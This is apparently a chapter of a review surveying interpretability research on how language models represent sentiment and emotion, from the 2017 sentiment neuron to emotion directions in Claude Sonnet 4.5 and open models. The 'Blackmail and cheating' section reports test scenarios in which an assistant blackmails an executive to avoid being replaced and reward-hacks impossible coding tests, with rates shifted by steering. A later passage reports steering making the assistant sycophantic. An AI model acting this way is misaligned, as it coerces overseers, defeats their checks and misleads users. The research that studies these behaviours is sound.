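Several years before these experiments, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI found something similar in real text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they wanted a network to learn a good representation of sentiment without labels. Earlier researchers had trained networks on novels and then used them to classify product reviews, with disappointing results. Radford and his colleagues suspected that the mismatch was partly to blame, so they trained theirs on 82 million Amazon reviews.

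Andreas points out that reviews have much the same structure as the toy encyclopedia. Customers contradict one another about whether a product is good, but a single review usually expresses one attitude. The network never received the star ratings, which recorded that attitude.

The network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, predicted text one byte (in English, usually one character) at a time. Training took about a month. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from its final state, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights towards zero. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous record was 90.2%, set by an ensemble of 30 models that had learned from labelled examples.

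The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and mostly on one. On film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values fell into two clearly separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off between them classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

OpenAI's researchers said they were "very surprised" by the result when they announced it in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). They also reported that in the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the unit's value dropped after "lost" and further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. This suggests that the unit responded to whole phrases as well as individual words.

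The researchers then fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote reviews. The network praised a hammock and some well-fitting trousers at the positive extreme, and complained about a broken product and a waste of money at the negative one. The negative reviews sometimes included favourable sentences, which Radford and colleagues thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They published samples but did not count how often the method worked, so this evidence for control is less precise than the encyclopedia's 89%.

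### Outside product reviews

The same network did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews, which are mostly about local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. With the full set of 598,000 reviews it reached 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a classifier that looked for common phrases of up to five words. Radford and colleagues suggested that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from Amazon reviews, and that a network working byte by byte tended to focus on the last few sentences of a long review.

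It did worse still at judging whether sentences that describe pictures and videos have similar meanings. Its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for an earlier method trained on books. It also did no better than other unsupervised methods at judging whether opinions in a more general dataset were positive or negative.

The original success was partly due to the corpus. The attitude of a product review influences a large share of its words, so tracking that attitude helps a model predict them. Radford and colleagues wrote that a model trained on books could not realistically be expected to capture the exact sentiment of a review. OpenAI's announcement, however, suggested that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. The 2017 experiment could not establish that, because it deliberately used text in which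 sentiment was unusually important.

### One neuron, one concept?

The network's overall performance was easy to reproduce. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, retrained the same design on the same reviews at NVIDIA and got similar accuracy on both sets of film reviews. The claim that a single neuron held nearly all the sentiment information did not hold up as well.

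Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, also retrained the network and again found a neuron that strongly predicted sentiment, although high values now meant negative instead of positive. They then trained classifiers on all the original network's units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier got right.

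| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron. Only about one in 41 of those sets would have included it.

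These results show that plenty of sentiment information exists outside the neuron, but not that the neuron is unimportant to the network. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but left it in the network while it was predicting text. The original experiment, which fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text, is still better evidence of what the neuron does.

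Donnelly and Roegiest found another weakness by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence. For a classifier that used the network's whole final state, accuracy on the Stanford sentences fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. A classifier that used the average state across the sentence was hardly affected. The final state therefore mostly reflected the latest sentiment in the text rather than the reviewer's overall opinion.

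Later work on transformers looked for a direction instead of a single neuron. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the Pythia models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. These models were all trained on general text rather than just reviews. Five methods of finding a sentiment direction gave similar results, and the directions were spread over many units. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the early layers of GPT-2 represented "doubt" as negative, but later layers usually reversed this, so the direction reflected more than a fixed list of positive and negative words.

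Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction from Pythia's activations while the model classified film reviews that it normally got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%), whereas removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the original direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. A comma expresses no sentiment, so the model must have stored information about the preceding words there and used it later, which fits the idea of pre-caching.

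The 2017 network may have concentrated sentiment in one unit because of its architecture. Radford and colleagues noted that an LSTM updates each unit separately, which could lead it to align concepts with individual units. Concentration also varies by concept. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that a few neurons were enough to identify interjections, while information about nouns was spread over many more.

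Individual neurons therefore don't generally represent one concept each. There is better evidence that a single direction in a model's activations represents sentiment, and the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also directions. But Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction combines several more specific features, and they can't rule out that it is just the difference between separate directions for positive and negative feeling.

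Sentiment is also much coarser than emotion, since fear, disgust and sadness are all negative. In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same Amazon reviews, chosen for their emotional content, and tested both on tweets labelled with eight emotions. Both models improved significantly with further training on labelled tweets, but the transformer still scored only 0.42 for anticipation and 0.37 for surprise, compared with 0.78 for anger (where 1 is perfect). Some of this gap probably comes from the labels, as surprise was rare and human raters often disagreed about a tweet's emotions.

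### A hidden cause planted in ordinary-looking text

Toy corpora give researchers full control over the hidden cause but look nothing like real writing, while in real reviews sentiment is mixed with everything else. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to combine control with more realistic text. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. A hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, set the direction. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its state and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it changed about every 20 tokens, rather like a mood that shifts during a story.

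Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents without giving it the variable. Because the exact probabilities behind the text were known, Jerpelea could calculate that even an ideal observer would identify the current state only 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the transformer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The probe also captured about half of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.49).

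Most of that success came from recognising how each state affects the choice of words. A second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could jump from any state to any other, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The first model did slightly better overall, but not in the opening stretch of each document, before the variable first changed. This is what should happen if its advantage came from knowing which states tend to follow which.

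The order of the states also affected how the model arranged them internally. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and looked for a circular pattern. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true one fitted best, but only in the model trained on the ring. If emotions work the same way, a model might place resentment near anger partly because one often follows the other in stories. But the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the states, and Jerpelea did not test whether changing these activations would change what the model wrote.

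None of this guarantees that a larger model will learn a particular hidden cause. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly without its final activations containing a full estimate of the hidden state. Andreas also warns that in decades of research on learning grammar without labels, programs often learned the wrong hidden structure.

The hidden causes in these experiments were also far simpler than most social concepts. Each had between two and eight possible values or ran along a single scale from negative to positive, and the researchers had either built it into the text or chosen text in which it was prominent. A small network's success in learning a built-in cause with eight values doesn't show whether a model trained on the web learns a concept as loosely defined as care.

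## Measurement and intervention: emotion concepts in large language models

Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then altered the ones it found to see whether the model's decisions changed. Other researchers have run related experiments on smaller models with public weights. They mostly agree that models represent positive and negative emotions separately, but many of the more detailed findings depend on how each team measured the representations.

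### From stories to directions

Anthropic's researchers used the averaging method to find a direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Claude itself wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to put up a fence. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total.

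The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "nervous", an athlete paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms and memorises the trophies in the display case. Without the ban, the direction might have detected only the word "nervous". The ban still leaves some verbal clues, such as sweaty palms, a stock sign of nerves.

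The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion *e*, they calculated

*v*ₑ = mean(activations on stories about *e*) − mean(activations across all the emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Some unrelated variation remained, so the researchers also collected activations on dialogues without emotional content. They found the directions along which these activations varied most, kept enough of them to account for half the variation, and deleted those components from every emotion direction. If the columns of **U** are the neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned direction is

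*v*ₑ′ = *v*ₑ − **UU**ᵀ*v*ₑ.

Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The researchers multiplied each direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, to see which words the direction makes more likely. The direction for "sad" raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the one for "desperate" raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt". The direction for "guilty" raised the scores of "guilt" and "guilty", although its stories had been written without those words, as instructed. The model therefore connects the behaviour in the stories with the name of the emotion.

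### How the emotions are arranged

Similar emotions have similar directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction for fear is close to that for anxiety, and the direction for sadness is close to that for grief, while joy and sadness point partly in opposite directions. Anthropic used principal component analysis to find the main axes. This method finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the line at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

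The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at *r* = 0.81 and the second with arousal at *r* = 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

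Anthropic's researchers were not surprised by this arrangement and treated it as a sanity check, since even static word vectors might show a similar one. The two components leave 59% of the variation unexplained, so they do not capture much of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

### Changing the meaning but not the words

Changing a passage's meaning while keeping almost all its words is a better test of whether the directions track more than vocabulary. In one of Anthropic's prompts, a user feels great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain and asks for help getting more. Only one digit changes between versions, making the dose either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening.

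The early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, most of all at the last token before the assistant's reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the direction was not tracking the user's stated mood. It may have been tracking fear, the danger itself, or the alarmed reply that the danger calls for, but this test doesn't show which.

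Context had a similar effect in another prompt. A user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, activation along the "happy" direction differed between the versions mainly at the word that changed. In later layers, the difference continued into the sentence about the party, where it peaked at the word "throwing". It was also large just before the reply.

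The model also handled negation in stages. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar activity in early layers, but by the late layers the activity for "not feeling" had dropped almost to zero. Tigges and colleagues had seen the same progression in GPT-2 with phrases such as "don't doubt it".

In a fourth set of prompts, two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. A fixed list of emotional words could not produce these results. The results come from a few hand-written templates, but they are good evidence that the directions generalise beyond particular words.

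### Whose emotion does a direction track?

People in a conversation often feel different emotions, so Anthropic researchers generated dialogues in which the user and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They then calculated separate directions for each party's emotion during the user's turns and during the assistant's turns.

The direction for the user's anger during the user's turn closely matched the direction for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Both were nearly at right angles to the direction for anger in whoever was not speaking. The model therefore has at least two representations of each emotion, one for the present speaker and one for the other speaker. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar directions, so the researchers found no sign of emotion representations reserved for the assistant.

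The researchers steered the model with both kinds of direction. When they gave it a plain greeting and added the direction for fear in the present speaker, the assistant wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. When they added the direction for fear in the other speaker, it told the user that they were safe. Adding the direction for anger in the other speaker made it apologise.

One possible reason is that the representation of another speaker's anger seems to include a likely reaction to it. The present-speaker emotions closest to anger in the other speaker were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. However, Claude wrote these dialogues too, and may have written more convincingly when the two emotions were a familiar pair.

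#### "Loving" before the reply

The "loving" direction is the most relevant to care. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of a suitable reply. One user complains that the last answer was useless, and another has put a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. In all eight, "loving" was substantially more active at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, than at the end of the user's message.

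Emotional activity at that colon also predicted the emotions in the first 20 tokens of the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message (*r* = 0.59). The model had therefore computed much of the reply's emotional tone before it produced the first word. Eight prompts are too few to show how general this is, and a model can prepare an affectionate reply without acting in someone's interests.

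#### The search for a lasting mood

People who receive bad news usually stay sad while they talk about something else. To look for an equivalent in a language model, Anthropic's researchers generated dialogues in which a character had a specified emotion and expressed it, hid it or discussed an unrelated topic. They trained one probe on all these situations to tell 15 emotions apart.

On held-out dialogues, the probe identified 71% of openly expressed emotions and 76% of hidden ones. When the character felt an emotion but chatted about a neutral topic, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their dialogues.

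The model may still store a lasting mood in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it may look back at earlier tokens whenever a character's mood becomes relevant. The researchers did find directions for emotions that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't show. When a character's creditor had threatened to kill him, steering towards the fear direction made the character insist that he was not afraid of anything.

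Results from smaller models are consistent with this failed search, although they can appear to contradict it. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B to identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's activations during its reply. The probes could still identify it hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner. But replies to angry users tend to stay soothing for several sentences, and a probe could detect the user's anger from that wording alone. The result shows that information about the original emotion lasts, but not that the model maintains a mood.

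### Steering the assistant's preferences

Anthropic first tested how the directions affected the assistant's stated preferences. The researchers offered it every ordered pair from a list of 64 activities and calculated an Elo score for each activity, a rating used in chess that is based on the results of many pairwise contests. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

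Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" direction was more active as the model processed them (*r* = 0.71), and lower when "hostile" was more active (*r* = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model only while it processed the descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities were evenly matched before steering, the steered one would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the emotion's original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85).

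This is evidence that emotion directions affect the model's choices, but the steering was very strong. The experiment used a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added direction was half as long as a typical set of activations at that layer. When asked to describe defrauding the elderly with "blissful" added at a strength of 0.3, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have occurred because the steering made the model worse at identifying the activity.

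### Blackmail and cheating

The tests of misconduct used much weaker steering. In one, an assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that a new AI system will soon replace it. Alex also learns that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic ran this test on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the evaluation so readily that it never resorted to blackmail.

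In the other experiment, the assistant had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the assistant could cheat with a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model meets the measured goal while defeating its purpose.

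The table shows how often the assistant misbehaved in the blackmail scenario and in the list task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

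Adding "desperate" made the assistant cheat more often on the list task, but its reasoning could still read as composed and methodical, so a person who read only the output might have missed the change. Suppressing "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, which the same reader would have noticed.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, because a very angry Alex exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the assistant expressed fewer moral reservations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so whether an emotion is positive or negative can't fully explain its effect. These differences make it unlikely that steering simply disrupted the model. But psychological explanations are easy to think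 of after seeing the results, so predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

Steering shows that changing activity can alter behaviour, but it doesn't show that changes occurring without steering do the same. To look for evidence that they do, the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering. Versions that produced more blackmail tended to have more "desperate" and less "calm" activity, even before the assistant began to reason. The relationship was imperfect and six prompts are a small sample, but it was in the same direction as the steering results.

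Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the assistant more sycophantic, meaning more willing to tell users what they wanted to hear. Steering away from these emotions made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the assistant politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to keep going. So the "loving" direction represents something like warmth or affection, and more of it can make the assistant worse at looking after someone.

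In these tests, the emotion directions affected the assistant's own conduct, which supports the strongest of the four claims about what it means for a model to "have" a concept. The evidence comes from one model in artificial situations, and Anthropic stresses that many other factors contribute to blackmail and reward hacking.

### The same arrangement in open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layer, the first component correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81.

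The results for arousal were much less consistent. The researchers used two sets of stories, one written by Gemma and the other by Apertus. In both models, the second component matched arousal better with Gemma's stories (up to 0.45) than with Apertus's (below 0.21). Since results for the same model differed this much between story sets, a weak result for arousal may be due to the stories rather than the model.

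Other methods also find valence and arousal but arrange the emotions in different shapes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) drew a two-dimensional map at every layer of two models, placing emotions according to the distances between their representations. The map resembled a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Its match with human ratings was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B but only 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

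*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead found a circle, like the one in a well-known psychological model of emotion. The study used regression to look for valence and arousal in directions drawn from 211,225 labelled texts. A method designed to find two dimensions will make them prominent, so the circle is weaker evidence than a shape that appears without being looked for. The steering results are more informative. Moving activations along the two axes changed how often Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B refused requests and how sycophantic they were, which suggests that the link between emotion and behaviour is not unique to Claude.

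### Positive against negative, with finer detail underneath

The studies of how models arrange emotions average over many texts for each emotion. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) examines how models organise individual comments. The researchers tested seven models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 36,308 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked each model which emotion a comment expressed and recorded the activations at the last position before the answer.

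They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups without using labels. In every model, the groups were most distinct when there were two. These two groups largely separated positive comments from negative, with an accuracy of 78% to 84% averaged over the two classes. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not divide as clearly.

The broad contrast organises the activations more strongly than the 28 categories do, a pattern the researchers call overcompression. The activations still contain the finer information. The next table compares what linear probes recovered with what the models answered when the prompt listed the options. The scores are macro F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect performance. The ranges for the models' own answers exclude the smallest model, which did much worse than the rest.

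| Categories | Linear probes | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 0.36–0.40 | 0.23–0.29 |
| 7 broader families | 0.51–0.56 | 0.33–0.37 |
| 4 sentiment classes | 0.62–0.65 | 0.35–0.43 |

The probes have an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of labelled comments how these particular annotators used the categories, while the models had to answer without that training on the annotators' labels. In Zhang and Zhong's experiments, the gap nearly closed as models grew. Their probe picked the correct emotional category out of seven 72% of the time in Qwen3-0.6B, while the model itself answered correctly only 51% of the time when prompted. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 81% and 79%, so the larger model could express most of what the probe found.

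Some of the overcompression may also come from the labels. Fear and nervousness were among the three pairs that k-means most often grouped together in every model, but human annotators often disagreed about nervousness too. Only 39 comments were labeled "grief". Iyer and colleagues therefore describe a mismatch with one dataset's categories and don't claim that the models lack distinctions people make.

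Their results are compatible with Anthropic's. The averages for the 28 categories spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so the structure here also goes beyond two groups. Averaging 1,200 stories about grief cancels out most of what distinguishes one story from another and leaves the grief. Individual comments also differ in subject, style and length, which can hide an emotion that the model represents.

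### Features, circuits and languages

If a model represents emotions as more than English vocabulary, some of the same internal patterns should appear in another language. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in English and Chinese with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because features are often easier to interpret than individual units.

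For each of 26 emotions, the researchers took up to ten words that people associate with it and collected every feature those words activated. In Gemma-2-9B, this selected 8,249 of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. This is a very broad definition of an emotional feature, since it includes about half the dictionary in each language.

The comparison between languages is more informative. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for valence and arousal. Features from both emotional sets predicted these ratings about as well as the full dictionary did, while features that were in neither set did significantly worse. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal. Some emotional information is therefore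 common to both languages, but because the inputs were single words, the experiment doesn't show that the features would respond to a description of a situation, such as someone taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol.

Wu and colleagues also steered with small sets of these features, such as 45 for fear. Gemma and Llama models wrote a sentence about each of 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in each one. The score for the intended emotion rose steadily as the steering got stronger. In another test, Gemma described a moving painting as an insult after being steered towards anger. These experiments show that steering can control the tone of text, but they don't test the kind of decisions Anthropic studied.

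Two other studies traced how emotional information moves through a network. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier positions. It switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far activity along an emotion direction fell. It then tested the highest-ranked heads by removing or strengthening them together. The ranking depends on choosing the direction well, since a head that strengthens a badly chosen direction would also rank highly.

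*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a model that accepts images. Earlier attention heads specialised in particular groups of sentiments, while later heads handled the whole range of emotions. Interfering with these heads affected performance, but interfering equally with random heads had almost no effect. Some earlier neurons corresponded to causes such as "killing", and later ones to states such as "angry". This order would make sense if the network identifies the event before the emotion.

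### When the method changes the answer

Which tokens to measure is among the most important choices researchers make when testing whether a model represents an emotion. Iyer and colleagues compared options in Llama-3.2-1B, using a score on which 1 means the unsupervised groups match the human labels exactly and 0 means they match no better than chance. The score was 0.171 when they asked about the emotion and used the last position. It fell to 0.106 without the question, and to 0.045 when they asked the question but averaged over the comment's tokens. Anthropic also averaged over tokens in its stories, so the same procedure can work well for finding directions from long passages and badly for sorting short ones.

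Removing neutral components can matter just as much. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They measured how often a direction ranked a text with the matching emotion above one with a different emotion, with 0.5 being chance. Removing the neutral components raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.88 in the 0.5B model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the 3B model. At the layers they chose, one component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text and obscured everything else. Anthropic reports that its main findings about Claude hold with or without this step, so its importance differs between models.

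Khan and colleagues also tested whether the models use these emotion directions by deleting all of them while the models judged tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models, whereas deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because activations vary far more along emotion directions than along random ones, so deleting the emotion directions is a bigger change.

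When the researchers scaled the deletions to make the changes equal in size, the extra loss from removing emotion shrank to 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scaled test may be too strict, since strong variation along a direction could indicate that the model uses it. Even so, most of the original drop can't count as evidence of an effect specific to emotion.

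Another difficulty is that the emotion directions together captured between 41% and 67% of a direction the researchers built from positive and negative texts alone. Deleting "emotion" therefore also deletes much of the ordinary contrast between good and bad, which the models were judging. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not shown a uniquely emotional mechanism. Anthropic's blackmail test is stronger on this point, because "happy" and "sad" had the same effect, while "desperate" and "sad" had opposite effects.

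### Evidence from base models

Most of these experiments used post-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, all seven models in the study by Iyer and colleagues, and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that Wu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues steered. Post-training teaches a model to respond to people's feelings, so it could have created or reshaped the emotion directions. Claude uses the same directions for any speaker, which suggests they formed before post-training but doesn't prove it.

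Base models provide more direct evidence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a Gemma model that had not been post-trained and checked which tokens they favoured. The direction for "nervous" favoured "nervously" and "anxiety", and the one for "proud" favoured "proudest" and "beaming". The lists also included emoji, words from other languages and some tokens with no evident connection to the emotion. Broadly, the base model linked the stories to the right words, as Claude had.

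Zhang and Zhong compared base and fine-tuned versions of seven models. Probes on the base versions correctly identified which of seven emotional categories applied between 69% and 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning sharpens a model's representation of emotion. When the probes used each message's plain text, accuracy rose slightly after fine-tuning in all four Qwen models and fell in all three Llama models. The fine-tuned version did better than the base version in all seven models only when the messages also had chat formatting.

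These probes were small neural networks, which can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. Another Qwen model labeled the texts and wrote some of them. The results still show that a base model contains most of the emotional information that the same probes can find in its fine-tuned version. They don't show whether the base model uses that information, because Zhang and Zhong did not alter its activations.

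## Control comparisons: how much word associations explain

Anthropic banned emotion words from its stories, but other words still hinted at the emotion. In one story for "desperate", a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife, and people who write about such troubles often use "desperate" nearby. A direction could therefore succeed on these stories by adding up word associations, even if the model didn't represent desperation as a state that someone is in.

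### A baseline with no context

Static word vectors show how much word associations alone can explain. Each vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. An algorithm learns it from the words that appear near that word in a large corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so "cold" has one vector for both a cold stare and a cold drink.

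The simplest way to represent a passage is to average the vectors of its words. If those vectors are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and *v* is the direction for an emotion, the passage's score is

*v* · (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n* = (*v* · *w*₁ + … + *v* · *w*ₙ) / *n*.

On the right-hand side, every word contributes a fixed amount, whatever words surround it. The method is in effect a list of words with weights, so it gives "Ann was calm and Ben was furious" the same score as "Ann was furious and Ben was calm".

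This method uses no information about word order or context, so its performance is a lower bound on how much word associations can explain. The true amount may be higher, because a language model learns from far more text and can pick up associations that depend on context.

Word associations alone predict people's emotional ratings of single words well. Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud showed this in 2017 for valence and arousal, using static word vectors. Finding those two dimensions in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned more than word associations.

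### Twelve emotions and the words around them

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several published analyses of language models, using static vectors in place of the models' activations. Anthropic had not released its stories, so the emotion test used new ones that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions and 100 topics. Qwen often named emotions despite instructions not to. Barenholtz removed 493 of the 1,300 texts, nearly all for that reason, leaving 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

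For each emotion, Barenholtz built a "story direction" with Anthropic's averaging method, then tested it on 188 stories about topics not used to build it. Barenholtz also built a "word direction" from the emotion names alone, by taking the static vector for the emotion's name and subtracting the average vector for the other eleven names.

The main measure was AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Khan and colleagues also used. AUC is the probability that a story about a direction's emotion scores higher on that direction than a story about another emotion, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also shows how often each method picked the right emotion out of twelve, for three widely used sets of static vectors.

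| Static vectors | Story direction, AUC | Story direction, correct | Word direction, AUC | Word direction, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% | 0.75 | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

Random guessing would be right 8% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11% of the time. The word directions did worse than the story directions but were still right three to four times as often as random guessing. The static vector for an emotion's name points towards the vocabulary of stories about that emotion, even when the name never appears in them.

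The stories came from a language model following instructions, which might have made their vocabulary unusually predictable. Barenholtz therefore also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human annotators labelled with 27 emotions. Static vectors reached an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, and removing them lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

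So a ban on naming emotions does not rule out an explanation based on word associations. This result is about Anthropic's method, not directly about Claude. A smaller model wrote the new stories, one for each combination of emotion and topic instead of twelve. The experiment sets a baseline for word associations, but it did not test any language model's activations on these stories, so it does not measure how far a language model exceeds that baseline.

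### Pain and its controls

A similar test on pain does allow a comparison with language models. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported that 25 open models had a direction separating descriptions of pain from other sentences. Their main set had 200 short first-person descriptions, half about physical, social or other kinds of pain and half about things such as fear, bad news and harmless bodily sensations. The language models scored an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, and a classifier using surface features such as keywords reached 0.73. Barenholtz then ran the same sentences through static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88.

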